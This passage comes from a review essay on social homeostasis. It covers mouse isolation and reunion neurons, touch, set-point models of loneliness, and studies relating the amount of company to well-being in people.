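In one variation, the researchers used light to stimulate the isolation neurons of group-housed mice for 5, 10 or 20 minutes while the mice were alone, then turned the light off and let a cagemate in. The mice sought more contact, and the increase was larger after longer stimulation. A few minutes of activity in these cells had an effect like that of a longer isolation, and the effect outlasted the activity. This is some of the best evidence that the neurons help build up the need for contact rather than just accompany it.

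The isolation neurons act through several routes. One leads to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant states. Stimulating this route made mice avoid the place where it happened but did not change how much contact they sought, so here too the unpleasantness seems separable from the drive for contact. Another leads to neurons that suppress appetite, and stimulating it made mice eat less. Isolated mice also lost weight. A third activates neurons that release oxytocin. Switching on oxytocin neurons during isolation strengthened the later rebound, and blocking the hormone's receptors weakened it. This supports the idea that oxytocin can rise during separation because it helps drive an animal back to company.

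Reunion neurons are mostly inhibitory, and some connect directly to isolation neurons. The researchers propose that company activates the reunion neurons, which then inhibit the isolation neurons. During isolation the inhibition disappears and the isolation neurons become active again. Reunion neurons also send many fibres to the VTA, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens, one of the VTA's main targets, when mice were reunited. Prolonging dopamine's action there made the rebound stronger. A reunion seems to start both a reward that keeps the mouse socialising and an inhibition that eventually lets it stop.

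If reunion neurons end the rebound, switching them off should prolong it, but it did not (last row of the table). This is the weakest point in the account. The researchers suggest that their method reached too few of the neurons or that other mechanisms also produce satiation, and either could be right. The experiments so far show that activity in these neurons can reduce the desire for contact, but not that a mouse needs them to become satisfied.

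### Touch

To find out which sense mice use to detect company, the researchers put a perforated divider across a cage, with one mouse on one side and two on the other. The mice could hear and smell each other but not touch. After three days, the lone mouse showed about as much rebound as a mouse housed completely alone.

Sight made little difference either. The strain with the strongest rebound goes blind from an inherited defect, and mice of that strain with restored vision behaved much the same. Mice that lacked a protein needed to detect certain pheromones through direct contact also showed normal rebound and satiation.

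Touch did affect how long mice sought contact after reunion. An hour beforehand, the researchers injected isolated mice with a drug that dulls touch neurons in the body without acting on the brain. These mice sought contact for longer than untreated ones, as a hungry animal might keep eating if it could not register the food. Genetically destroying some kinds of touch neuron instead weakened the rebound. The researchers suggest that these animals had lacked normal social touch all their lives and so noticed its absence less. That is reasonable, but it means that losing touch can either prolong or reduce the search for company, depending on when the loss begins.

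The researchers then tested touch without company. They offered mice two plastic tunnels, one bare and one lined with soft cloth. After a day alone, mice of the sensitive strain preferred the soft tunnel, but group-housed mice did not. In another test, isolated mice met a cagemate, ran through a soft tunnel 30 times in about ten minutes, and met the cagemate again. They sought less contact at the second meeting. Mice that ran through a bare tunnel instead sought about as much contact as before, so neither tiredness from running nor the first meeting explains the drop.

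In mice that had spent three days alone, running through a soft tunnel also quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons. These percentages are uncertain because they come from only 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons, but the effect on these neurons is large. The Yale neuroscientist Steve Chang, who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that it is "almost like you can override the system by providing sensory cues".

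This result is hard to reconcile with another from the same study. In four mice, the neurons responded differently to a returning cagemate than to an unfamiliar female, a pup, a castrated male or food. It is odd that a soft tunnel imitates a sister better than a living stranger does. Perhaps mice touch strangers less, or perhaps wariness of a stranger interferes. Mice that sleep in a heap with their sisters would rarely have company without touch, so until someone measures how much gentle touch each encounter involves, it is hard to say which of the two the circuit regulates.

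### Comparison with the hunger circuit

The hunger and fullness neurons are in the arcuate nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, and are called AgRP and POMC neurons after proteins they make. The isolation and reunion neurons similarly form two opposing groups. One drives the animal to correct a deficit, and the other becomes active as it does so. Researchers have found comparable arrangements for thirst and sleep. The resemblance makes it more plausible that the brain treats company as a need, because evolution may have used one kind of circuit for several needs.

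The two circuits also interact. Appetite-suppressing cells, including POMC neurons, become active during isolation, so a lack of company reduces hunger. Hunger can also take precedence over the need for company. This competition is useful to an animal that cannot eat and look for its group at the same time.

The circuits for hunger, thirst and social contact are less alike in what they measure, because the body has no store of touch that runs down as nutrients and water do. The isolation neurons may themselves keep a record of time without touch, since more of them become active over the first hours alone and a few grow steadily more active. Nobody has yet identified the level the brain compares that record with, so the model's set point is still inferred from behaviour. Yuki Oka of the California Institute of Technology pointed out to The Transmitter that mice die without food, water or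 sleep but not without company, though he thinks many of the same principles of regulation apply.

### Other strains, males and primates

The Harvard researchers tested only adult females, because isolated males tend to fight or mate when they meet other mice, which would obscure a desire for company. They usually tested between five and twelve animals in each experiment, but only three for the dopamine recordings. Samples this small are normal in the field and can reveal large effects, but they are little help in measuring how much individuals vary.

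All six strains showed some rebound, but it was strong in one (FVB), moderate in three and weak in two. A strain's rebound was unrelated to its known sensitivity to stress. The isolation neurons were more active in FVB mice than in C57 mice, a very common laboratory strain with a moderate rebound. This is consistent with the neurons' proposed role. But C57 mice showed no preference for the soft tunnel, even after a longer isolation, so touch may play a smaller role in other strains.

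Working independently at Cornell University, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) isolated female C57 mice for three days and then introduced an unfamiliar female (*Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*). The isolated mice investigated her more than group-housed mice did, made more ultrasonic calls and often mounted her, which group-housed females never did. Neurons in the preoptic area, the region that includes the medial preoptic nucleus, became active during these meetings. Temporarily silencing them reduced all three behaviours.

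These Cornell neurons and the Harvard team's reunion neurons are both active in company, but the Cornell neurons promote contact while the reunion neurons reduce it. So activity during a reunion is not enough to identify a satiety neuron. Zhao and colleagues think the two teams labelled different cells, partly because their own mice went back to being alone for a day after the meeting used for labelling, which would favour cells that drive contact over cells that signal satisfaction. In *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors*, Fukumitsu, Kaneko and colleagues (2022) had already traced contact-seeking in female mice to neurons in the same area that respond to a hormone called amylin.

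The Cornell results also raise doubts about whether rebound measures only sociability. When the researchers permanently destroyed the neurons instead of silencing them, mounting decreased but investigation and calling did not, so other circuits can apparently compensate for part of the loss. Zhao and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the behaviour of isolated females is friendly at all.

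Isolated males spent more time investigating both sexes, but their preoptic neurons became more active only after they met females, and silencing these neurons reduced mounting without affecting investigation or calls. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, a 2025 study of male mice, links the males' rebound after isolation to the insular cortex, which is outside the hypothalamus. Because the study included no females, it is unclear whether the sexes use different circuits or researchers have looked in different places.

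*The lateral habenula as a master regulator*, a 2025 review, offers some support from rats. It describes an experiment in which the lateral habenula of adolescent rats was more active the longer they had been alone. When the rats rejoined others and played, activity fell in one part of the region. Inactivating the habenula reduced their play. In the Harvard study, however, stimulating the route from the isolation neurons to the habenula did not increase contact. The region may be necessary for the rebound but unable to produce it by itself.

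Evidence from primates is much thinner and does not match the mouse results closely. *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors* reports that in marmosets, small monkeys that live in families, temporarily inactivating an amylin-sensitive part of the preoptic area stopped older siblings from caring for infants but left their other social behaviour unchanged. A drug that counteracts oxytocin did reduce physical contact with other family members. These animals had not been isolated, so the experiment does not test the rebound, but the results are a reason not to assume that the preoptic area has the same function in people.

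### The four tests

Mice pass the deprivation test, at least for isolation of up to five days. Both rebound and the activity of the isolation neurons grow with time alone. However, contact in these experiments took the animals almost no effort. Requiring a mouse to press a lever many times to reach a cagemate would be a more demanding test of how much it wants contact. The result also holds only for fairly short isolation. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, found that extended isolation of young mice lowered their motivation to seek company.

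The evidence on satiation is better in mice than in people. A mouse's desire for company falls during a reunion, and the touch experiments indicate that this is because the mouse has received something it lacked. Running through soft tunnels reduced the rebound in social contact, while the same amount of running through bare tunnels did not, and dulling touch made the rebound last longer. Tiredness and lack of time would explain neither result.

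In the Harvard study, the effects of isolation on female mice seemed specific to social need. Isolation reduced their appetite and did not increase their interest in objects, and neither physical restraint nor food deprivation activated the isolation or reunion neurons. Whether this holds for males is less certain. *Social isolation recruits amygdala–medial prefrontal cortex projections to escalate alcohol drinking* (Patel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that isolated male mice drank more alcohol, while isolated females drank less. The excitability of one pathway from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex also changed in opposite directions in the two sexes. A study that used only females could therefore make the effects of isolation look more specific than they are in mice generally.

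None of these studies gave mice too much company, so they did not test whether mice keep social contact near a set point or only seek a minimum amount. The closest test was stimulating the reunion neurons of group-housed mice, which should imitate a surplus of contact. The mice did not withdraw, but they were already interacting so little that a further drop would have been hard to see. A better experiment would crowd the mice, give them a way to leave, and record whether they leave and how active the two sets of neurons are.

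## Why does short isolation raise the wish for company while long isolation can lower it?

According to the social homeostasis model, long isolation lowers an animal's set point, the level of contact it is used to. An animal that has been alone for a day still has its old set point, so it senses a shortage. After weeks alone, the set point has dropped, and the company the animal used to keep now feels like too much. Lee and colleagues proposed this in 2021 to explain why isolated animals at first seek others out and later fight or avoid them. Nobody has measured the drop directly, and fear or learned expectations could explain much of the same behaviour.

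### The full model

The detector estimates what Lee and colleagues call social utility, which combines how good an animal's contact is with how much of it there is:

social utility = quality × quantity

Because the quantity and quality of contact multiply, a large amount of one cannot make up for very little of the other. A day among indifferent strangers has little utility, and so does a minute with a much-loved sister. Quality depends on the partner and on what the animal knows about them. The animal can judge a stranger only by outward signs such as age, sex and smell, but with a familiar partner it can also use their shared history and relative rank.

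The control centre then subtracts the set point, which is the animal's ideal level of social utility:

deviation = social utility − set point

The effector responds to a negative result, or deficit, with approach, calling or play, and to a positive result, or surplus, with avoidance or aggression. In people, it may also influence thoughts. *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* suggests that someone who feels short of company might decide that a curt friend was only stressed, or think of a person they feel close to.

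Lee and colleagues' definition of utility has a flaw, because more contact raises utility only up to an optimum and then lowers it. A week with almost no contact and a week with too much could therefore have the same utility, and the control centre would lack the information needed to direct the animal towards others or away from them. Cressy and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 revision of the model by defining utility simply as the product of quality and quantity.

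### Candidate brain regions

Researchers have proposed brain regions for each component, with very uneven support:

| Component | Main candidates | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Smell pathways leading to the medial amygdala; parts of the hippocampus; medial prefrontal cortex for rank | Animals use these areas to recognise others or judge rank, but nobody has shown that the areas keep a tally of contact |
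| Control centre | Medial prefrontal cortex; anterior cingulate cortex | Indirect, from their general role in prediction and valuation |
| Effector, approach | Dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area and dorsal raphe | Stimulating them makes mice more sociable |
| Effector, withdrawal | Medial amygdala; ventromedial hypothalamus | Stimulating them makes mice attack, but the link to a surplus of contact is untested |

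The effectors have the best support because experimenters can switch the neurons on and watch what the animal does. The evidence for the detector is good but limited. For example, silencing the output of one part of the hippocampus disrupts a mouse's memory for other mice but leaves other kinds of memory intact. An animal needs this memory to judge the quality of contact, but it would need it even if it had no social set point.

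The control centre makes the system homeostatic, but it is the component whose location is least certain. Cressy and colleagues chose the two prefrontal areas because these areas help predict and value events and restrain emotional responses. No recording has yet shown either area comparing contact with a preferred level. Lee and colleagues call the brain locations they propose speculative and expect many of the functions to be spread across several regions. In mice, neurons in the preoptic circuit both respond to the loss of company and drive the search for it, which also suggests that the brain may not keep the three jobs separate.

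### From seeking company to avoiding it

Padilla-Coreano, Tye and Zelikowsky (2022), in *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, call it a paradox that isolation has opposite effects depending only on how long it lasts. Rodents and people become friendlier and seek more contact after a short isolation, but flies, rodents and people may become aggressive, avoidant or socially anxious after a long one. For rodents, the review defines short as less than a week and long as more than two weeks.

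The timing of this change varies widely between species. Lee and colleagues cite work in which Siamese fighting fish became aggressive after as little as 15 minutes alone, while rats were still friendlier than usual after seven days. In one experiment, adult mice became more aggressive after 48 hours of isolation but not after 24. In another, their aggression rose for about four weeks before levelling off.

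The timing is unsettled even in mice. *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits* reports that adolescent males interacted more after a week alone, and the Harvard team's females still showed a strong rebound after ten days. These animals differed in age, sex and strain, and the females were meeting their own sisters, whereas aggression tests often put an unfamiliar male into another male's cage. Some of the apparent effect of isolation length may therefore come from which mouse the animal meets.

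### A falling set point

In the model, an effector switches off once it has restored contact. Lee and colleagues propose that if it keeps failing, the animal tries less hard and its set point moves gradually towards the amount of contact it actually gets. This could be useful because searching endlessly for absent company wastes energy and exposes the animal to danger. They suggest that the change could be triggered by how long the animal has lacked contact or by how hard it has tried to restore it, and leave future experiments to determine which.

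The same company can be welcome at one time and excessive at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality runs from 0 to 1, quantity is in hours a week, and Mara has a set point of 12. She moves to a city where she knows almost nobody, and a year later she goes home for a week.

| Stage | Contact | Utility | Set point | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 20 hours × 0.6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
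| First month away | 5 hours × 0.6 | 3 | 12 | −9 |
| A year later | 5 hours × 0.6 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Visit home after a year | 20 hours × 0.6 | 12 | 4 | +8 |

If Mara had gone home after the first month, the visit would have restored her to exactly 12, and she would have enjoyed it. After a year, the same 20 hours with the same people are 8 units too many, so she makes excuses and leaves early.

The third row shows a difficulty that the model's proponents do not address. A falling set point narrows the gap between wanted and actual contact, so after a year Mara should hardly feel lonely. That may be true of people who come to like a solitary life, but chronically lonely people go on feeling the gap for years. As it stands, the model fits a mouse that has lost interest in company better than a person who longs for company but stays at home. It might account for chronic loneliness if the set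 point fell only part of the way, or if it fell for the amount of contact but not for its quality.

By the same reasoning, Padilla-Coreano and colleagues predict that chronically crowded animals will come to want more company than before. Studies of crowding have measured stress rather than preference, and their results are mixed. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, mice kept eight to a standard cage had raised stress hormones after one day and after seven, but not after fourteen. We would expect this if their set point had risen, but stress responses often fade with repetition for other reasons. Baboons, by contrast, had raised cortisol both after four days of crowding and after months of it.

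### The range an animal tolerates

A thermostat that responded to every tiny change in temperature would run constantly. Cressy and colleagues therefore include a dynamic range around the set point, within which contact can vary before the effector responds. They propose that experience changes both the width of this range and the set point itself.

If Mara's range originally extended 3 units either side of her set point, any week between 9 and 15 units would have suited her. If after her year away it extends only 1 unit either side of 4, her usual 3 units fall just inside the range, so she no longer looks for company, but the visit home is 7 units above the upper limit. Cressy and colleagues expect chronic isolation to both lower the set point and narrow the range. A person whose set point had fallen but whose range had stayed wide would find the same visit easier.

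They propose that the range is widest in animals that have experienced moderate, manageable stress, and narrower in those that have experienced very little or far too much. Some of their evidence comes from young monkeys that experimenters separated from their mothers for six one-hour periods. These monkeys later explored more, made fewer distress calls and had lower cortisol. In another experiment, mice spent 15 minutes a day for a week with an aggressive mouse, and afterwards interacted more with an unfamiliar mouse.

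These experiments show that mild adversity can help animals cope with later stress, but not how much company an animal will put up with before it withdraws, which is what the dynamic range is supposed to be. The proposal is also partly circular, because its glossary defines moderate stress as stress that widens the range. To test it, researchers would have to decide which stresses count as moderate before seeing the result.

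### Long isolation in mice and flies

Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues (2018) provide the most detailed animal evidence in *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state induced by chronic social isolation stress*. They found that two weeks of isolation changed the behaviour of mice in several ways, but 24 hours did not. According to *Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on addiction, the mice isolated for two weeks were more aggressive towards a submissive intruder, interacted less with other mice and reacted more strongly to electric shocks. They also stayed frozen for longer after seeing a dark disk expand overhead, which a mouse treats as an approaching predator.

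Two weeks alone also raised levels of a signalling molecule, tachykinin 2, across the brain. Blocking its receptor in one part of the hypothalamus reduced the aggression, and blocking it in two other regions reduced different kinds of fear. When the researchers raised the molecule's level in group-housed mice and activated the neurons that make it, the mice fought more and stayed afraid for longer.

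These results confirm that long isolation produces a different state from short isolation, but they only partly fit a falling set point. Wanting less company would not explain why a mouse becomes more afraid of a predator or a shock. A general state of defensiveness would explain the fear, the fighting and the avoidance together. The model's supporters could answer that isolation both lowers the set point and increases fear, but the increase in fear may be enough to explain what the mice did. Stress hormones are probably not the whole cause of this defensiveness, since *Stress Varies Along the Social Density Continuum* notes that chronic isolation markedly changes the behaviour of adult rodents without any apparent rise in corticosterone, their main stress hormone.

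Aggression also may not mean that a mouse has had too much company. Mice will work for access to another mouse they can attack, so fighting may itself be rewarding. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues reply that these experiments usually give docile opponents to mice that were selected for aggression or were used to winning, whereas isolated mice fight without that history. Their reply weakens the objection but does not show that isolated mice would rather be alone.

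Researchers studying flies have mostly measured sleep and feeding. *Social isolation upregulates takeout expression in female Drosophila melanogaster to promote sucrose preference* (2026) describes earlier work in which chronically isolated males slept less, ate more and showed a pattern of gene activity like that of starving flies. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues add that short isolation did not have these effects on sleep and feeding, which they take as a further sign that short and long isolation differ in kind.

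The fly results are less consistent than this suggests. In *Social Isolation Causes Behavioural Abnormalities and Reduces Synaptic Proteins in the Brains of Drosophila*, isolation reduced sleep in males but not in females, which slept slightly more during the day. *A genetic screen for Drosophila social isolation mutants and analysis of sex pistol* reports that isolated flies had a normal appetite but a lower body weight. In *Environmental modulation of social isolation-induced sleep loss in Drosophila*, Castillo, Gugala and colleagues (2026) let isolated flies see, smell or touch others through a divider, but none of these cues, alone or combined, restored their sleep. The flies therefore lacked more than the kind of simple cue that a soft tunnel gives a mouse. But poor sleep doesn't show whether a fly wants more company, less or the same amount, so these experiments reveal little about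 a set point.

### Chronic loneliness in people

In Cacioppo's account of loneliness as a warning signal, isolation should make an animal watchful as well as eager to return to its group. Matthews and Tye note that lonely people often have high anxiety and react strongly to negative social cues, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that lonely people notice social threats sooner than others do. This watchfulness may protect someone for a short time, but if it lasts, a lonely person may see hostility where there is none and avoid the people who could help.

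*Loneliness and social conformity* (Haihambo, Layiwola and colleagues, 2025) reports that loneliness and social anxiety are linked in both directions over time, as they would be in such a cycle. Longitudinal results are better evidence than a single survey, though something else, such as poor health or unemployment, could still raise both. Other people may also keep the cycle going. On average, people rate lonely individuals as less likeable and less socially skilled, so some of the rejection that lonely people expect may be real.

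Laboratory evidence that lonely people are more alert is patchy. Haihambo and colleagues describe a gambling task with social feedback in which socially anxious people valued social engagement less and had stronger responses in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Lonely people did not differ from others in the same task, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. In another study, the amygdala response to repeated fearful faces faded more slowly in lonely men, but not in lonely women. Loneliness and social anxiety often occur together, so some of the alertness that researchers attribute to loneliness may come from anxiety.

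Evidence on reward is just as mixed. In one study, the striatum of lonely people responded less strongly to pleasant social pictures than to pleasant pictures of objects. Other studies found no difference, or found one only for pictures of people close to the participant.

A fallen set point would also explain why the lonelier participants in Tomova and colleagues' scanner experiment had a smaller midbrain response to pictures of company, since a day alone is a smaller loss to someone who has come to expect little company. But the order could be the reverse, with people who find company less rewarding making fewer friends and becoming lonely as a result. Or lonelier people may have expected less pleasure from the cheerful strangers in the pictures. The experiment measured loneliness only when people joined, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. It also excluded anyone with a high loneliness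 score, so it reveals even less about chronic loneliness.

### Testing the model

No one has measured a person's social set point independently of how that person behaves. Physiologists also infer the set point for body temperature from the body's responses, but they can measure temperature itself with a thermometer. Researchers studying social contact have to estimate both the set point and the quantity it regulates, often from the same behaviour they want to explain.

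This makes the model hard to refute, because it can explain whatever an isolated animal does. In the model's terms, an animal that seeks company has a deficit, one that avoids company has a surplus because its set point has fallen, and one that does neither has contact within its dynamic range. Each addition since 2019 has made it easier to fit the model to results after the fact. Cressy and colleagues, for example, discuss why infants in hunter-gatherer societies spend up to 90 per cent of their time in physical contact with someone, compared with 18 per cent in a Western sample. They suggest that Western infants, who cry unsoothed for longer, might adapt by wanting less contact or by tolerating a wider range of it. They do make a testable prediction, that predictable care leads to the first outcome and variable care to the second, but they have no measurements of either quantity to check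 it.

Haihambo and colleagues explain withdrawal without assuming a set point for contact. In their account, the brain predicts what other people will do and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. People who have often felt rejected come to expect rejection, and may expect it so firmly that they discount friendly signals. They then avoid company, so they never get the evidence that would change their minds. In one study that the article cites, lonelier people expected partners to be less trustworthy and gave more weight to bad news about partners who had started out dishonest. Both this account and the model predict that short isolation drives people towards others and long loneliness drives them away, so observing that sequence is not enough to show which explanation is right.

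Learned expectation fits chronic loneliness better, because someone can expect rejection and still want company as much as ever. It is much less convincing for mice, because a mouse kept alone in a cage for two weeks becomes aggressive without having been rejected. Avoidance in lonely people and in isolated mice may therefore have different causes, in which case the paradox does not need a single explanation.

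Defenders of the set point have two replies. First, Padilla-Coreano and colleagues argue that isolation is unusual among stressors. The negative effects of other stressors vary in strength with intensity and duration but tend to stay the same in kind, while isolation's effect on social behaviour reverses, and a moving set point explains the reversal. Second, other physiological set points commonly move. For instance, soldiers who repeatedly work in the heat develop a lower core temperature, which Cressy and colleagues interpret as a shift of the set point. It is reasonable to let a social set point move too, provided the theory specifies when and in which direction.

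Crowding would be a good test of the theory that the set point follows experience. If the theory is right, animals that have lived in crowded cages for weeks should afterwards work harder for company than animals from ordinary cages. If long isolation changes behaviour only by making animals defensive, there is no reason to expect this result, and crowding might make them defensive too, because it is also stressful.

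Another test would let a mouse that has been alone for weeks control a door to a cage-mate. If its set point has fallen, it should still open the door, but for shorter visits than before its isolation. If it is frightened, it should hesitate to open the door, but stay longer once it finds that nothing bad happens. The partner's behaviour should also matter more if fear or expectation is the cause. *The sting of social isolation*, a commentary on an experiment with bees, reports that isolated bees interacted abnormally with one another but not with a bee that had grown up in company. A lowered set point alone can't easily explain this, because it should affect how an isolated bee behaves with any partner.

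For people, the accounts make different predictions about what would lead a withdrawn person to seek company again. If the person expects rejection, the wish for company should have been there all along, and a few clearly friendly encounters should help quickly. If the set point has fallen, the person should want little company even when certain of a welcome, and the wish should return slowly as contact increases. Cressy and colleagues call for studies that first establish each individual's usual preference and then follow it through controlled changes in contact. Before the isolation begins, researchers would need to ask people separately how much company they want, how they expect it to go, and how much variation they can tolerate.

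## Do people stop wanting company, approval or status once they have enough?

People who wish to be alone are more likely to be alone a few hours later, and company beyond a moderate amount adds little to people's happiness. Both findings suggest that the desire for company has a limit, but neither proves that the limit is a set point. Approval and status seem less likely to satisfy people the way food satisfies hunger. People post on social media sooner when likes arrive faster, and people with high status want status more than people without it do.

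A guest who leaves a party at midnight may have had enough company, may be tired, or may have a train to catch. Only the first reason is evidence of a set point. If she has had enough company, she will leave even after a rest or with a later train available. If she is tired, a rest should revive her interest, and she might be happy to sit quietly with a friend. If she is leaving for the train, she will stay if it is cancelled. Experiments on mice could rule out tiredness and lack of time, but studies of people in daily life mostly record that someone stopped, not why.

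### The wish to be alone

In the psychology thesis *Affiliation Motivation in Everyday Experiences*, O'Connor (1993) proposed a homeostatic model of everyday sociability, in which each person has an optimal range of social contact and seeks company or solitude to get back within it. He compared this model with psychologist Irwin Altman's privacy regulation theory, in which openness to others and withdrawal from them are opposing forces, and the more a person is in one state, the more they are drawn to the other.

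Both theories predict that someone stuck in unwanted company will try to get away, so we can't use that behaviour to choose between them. They differ about people who already have what they want. In O'Connor's model, someone who is alone and glad of it is still making up a shortage of solitude and should stay alone for a while, whereas in Altman's theory the same person should be starting to seek company.

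O'Connor gave 66 people beepers and had them record, at each signal, whether they were alone and whether they wanted to be. O'Connor found that people who were in the state they wanted, alone or with others, were still in it at the next signal more often than chance would predict, which favours the homeostatic model.

They might also have stayed because they were in the middle of something. O'Connor and his supervisor, Lorne Rosenblood, addressed this in 1996 in the study researchers usually cite as evidence that people regulate their social contact. What people wanted at one signal predicted whether they would be in company over the next four hours or so, but being in company already did not. People were also less likely to remain in a situation they had not wanted, which O'Connor and Rosenblood took as a sign of satiation.

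The 1996 analysis had a serious statistical flaw because it treated repeated answers from one person as if they came from different people. Sociable people tend both to want company and to have it, so pooling everyone's answers can make wanting company seem to predict later contact, even if no individual has more contact after wanting it more than usual. Hall set out to correct this flaw in *The Regulation of Social Interaction in Everyday Life*.

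Hall texted 54 students and 62 older adults five times a day for five days. Each time, Hall asked whether they had interacted with anyone in the last ten minutes and how much they would like to be completely alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hall then compared each person's 25 or so answers with that person's average.

The main result held. When someone's wish to be alone was one point higher than usual, their odds of being in contact with anyone at the next message, on average a little over two hours later, were about 10 per cent lower. For a three-point rise, the odds would be about 27 per cent lower. The effect was modest but similar in students and older adults. As in 1996, being in company at one message did not predict being in company at the next.

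If people act to correct unwanted company, those who are with others now should be less likely to have company later when they wish to be alone than when they do not. Hall found no such difference. The study therefore supports the claim that people's wishes guide their contact, which almost any theory of motivation would predict, but not the more distinctive claim of satiation, that too much contact makes people withdraw from it.

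Hall doubts that such a study can measure satiation. Whether someone has had enough company depends on how much they have already had and how much they need, but each message asked about only ten minutes. A person could spend two hours in meetings between messages and appear to have been alone. Five messages a day may also be too few to follow a need that rises and falls within hours.

Two other results fit the comparison with hunger poorly. A person's wish at night to be alone did not predict contact the next morning, and their average wish to be alone over one day did not predict contact the next day. In mice, the need for company built up over several days of isolation. The comparison with mice is loose, because Hall measured wishes rather than deficits, and few of these people went a whole day without seeing anyone. Morning contact also depends on who someone lives with.

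Contact and the wish for it also rose together until mid-afternoon and then fell. If contact satisfied the wish, the wish should have fallen as contact accumulated over the day. Hall suggests that sociability has a daily rhythm, like other bodily processes. A set point that shifted over the day would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to want company most when others are around.

Hall's figures show that too much company is an ordinary experience. The participants, mostly employed or studying Americans, were in contact with others 71 per cent of the time. By subtraction, they were in company while preferring to be alone about 14 per cent of the time, and alone while preferring company about 9 per cent.

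### Happiness and the amount of company

A larger body of research is about how happiness changes with the amount of company people have. If people need only a minimum amount of company, happiness should rise until they reach it and then level off. If they have a set point, happiness should rise up to that point and then fall.

Kushlev, Heintzelman and colleagues (2018), in *The declining marginal utility of social time for subjective well-being*, looked at whether well-being levels off as social time increases, using four studies with more than 250,000 participants. Ren, Stavrova and Loh (2022), in *Nonlinear effect of social interaction quantity on psychological well-being*, used six studies with about 160,000 participants to test whether well-being levels off or declines as people interact more. Both teams fitted straight lines that meet at a bend and let the data determine where the bend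 falls. This is a better test than fitting a single symmetrical curve, which has to turn down somewhere and can suggest a decline that is not in the data.

| Study | People | Measure of contact | Location of the bend | Gain beyond the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushlev and colleagues | 243,075 people in 166 countries | Hours with family and friends in a day | 3 hours for daily experience, 5 for rating of life | None |
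| Kushlev and colleagues | About 10,000 Americans | Hours a day with socialising as the main activity | 2.5 hours | None |
| Ren and colleagues | 129,228 adults in 29 European countries | How often they met others socially | Once a month | Much smaller |
| Ren and colleagues | About 22,000 American middle-school pupils | Number of schoolmates they spent time with | 5 schoolmates | Much smaller |
| Ren and colleagues | 461 online workers keeping a diary | Hours interacting with others in a day | 7 hours for happiness, 10 for social well-being | None for happiness, small for social well-being |
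| Ren and colleagues | 9,555 Dutch adults over ten years | How often they spent evenings with others | About once a month | None for happiness, small for satisfaction with social contacts |

In the European survey, each step up the frequency scale was associated with an increase in happiness of 11 per cent of the happiness scale up to "once a month", and 2 per cent beyond that. The curve did not turn down in any of Ren and colleagues' six studies.

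One of the six studies was designed to detect any downturn. Five times a day, 272 people in Britain reported which kinds of people they had dealt with in the past hour, such as a partner, children, colleagues or customers. Dealing with several kinds ought to be tiring, because it means switching between roles such as spouse, parent and employee within an hour. People felt better when they had dealt with one kind of person than with none, but dealing with more kinds made no further difference.

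Another study was an experiment in which Ren and colleagues gave 157 American students a personality test and then a made-up forecast that their future job would involve other people rarely, to some extent or constantly. Students expected to be happier in the moderately social job than in the solitary one, and about as happy in the constantly social job as in the moderately social one. These are predictions, and the students may be wrong about what would make them happy.

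The bends range from once a month to several hours a day because the studies counted different things, so they do not mark a set point for the average person. Someone who meets friends once a month may spend every evening with a spouse, and the Dutch survey left out household members. Kushlev and colleagues warn against treating their figures as recommendations.

The effects were also small. In the worldwide survey, hours with family and friends accounted for 1.5 per cent of the variation in how pleasant people's day had been and 0.2 per cent of the variation in how they rated their lives. Most of the data are correlational, so the link may arise because happier people spend more time with others. The Dutch study partly addresses this by adjusting for each person's happiness a year earlier.

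A flattening curve is also weaker evidence for homeostasis than it may seem. Kushlev and colleagues point out that the same pattern holds for money, where a rise in income from $10,000 to $20,000 adds far more to a person's happiness than a rise from $140,000 to $150,000. That doesn't mean the brain has a set point for money or that rich people stop wanting more of it. The next hour of socialising or the next dollar adds less happiness, but a person may still pursue it. Across the studies and measures that Kushlev and colleagues used, 55 per cent of people socialised beyond the point at which the benefits levelled off.

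An older experiment by the psychologist Ed Diener and others came closer to measuring what people want. As Kushlev and colleagues describe it, participants imagined that they would live to 90 and said how many years they would give up to have a certain amount of social time each day. They would give up almost 22 years for two hours a day but only about 19 for eight, so they apparently valued eight hours less than two, as one would expect if eight were too many. But the choice was hypothetical and rather strange, and the answers may not predict well what people would do.

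### Why the curve flattens but does not fall

Ren and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a downturn. The benefits of company may outweigh burdens such as the strain of supporting other people. Alternatively, very high levels of contact may be bad for people, but they cut back before reaching those levels. Cutting back is usually easier than finding more company, because it doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

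If people do cut back before they get too much company, a working set point would produce a flat curve of happiness against hours of company. Suppose Ana wants two hours of company a day, Ben wants eight, and each gets what they want. Both are content, so the curve is flat from two to eight hours, even though Ana would be miserable with Ben's schedule and Ben would be lonely with hers. A survey comparing them would show no harm from additional company because neither had to take more than they wanted.

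To test this, future studies could ask people how much company they want as well as how much they have, as both teams recommend. Ren and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning people to low, moderate or high levels of contact for several weeks, so that people like Ana could not choose the low level. They looked for signs that personality changes the shape of the curve and found none. That counts slightly against individual set points, which would lead us to expect introverts to do badly at high levels of contact. However, introverts who avoid high levels would not appear in the data for those levels.

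Other research provides some evidence of a downturn at high levels of contact. An earlier study by two members of Ren's team found that frequent contact was associated with a lower risk of death, but that the relationship reversed among people who socialised every day. Poor health could explain this, since seriously ill people often get daily visits. Ren and colleagues also cite research linking too little time alone with lower well-being. This more directly supports the idea that people can have too much company, because it concerns people who have less solitude than they want.

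### Need, tiredness and other activities

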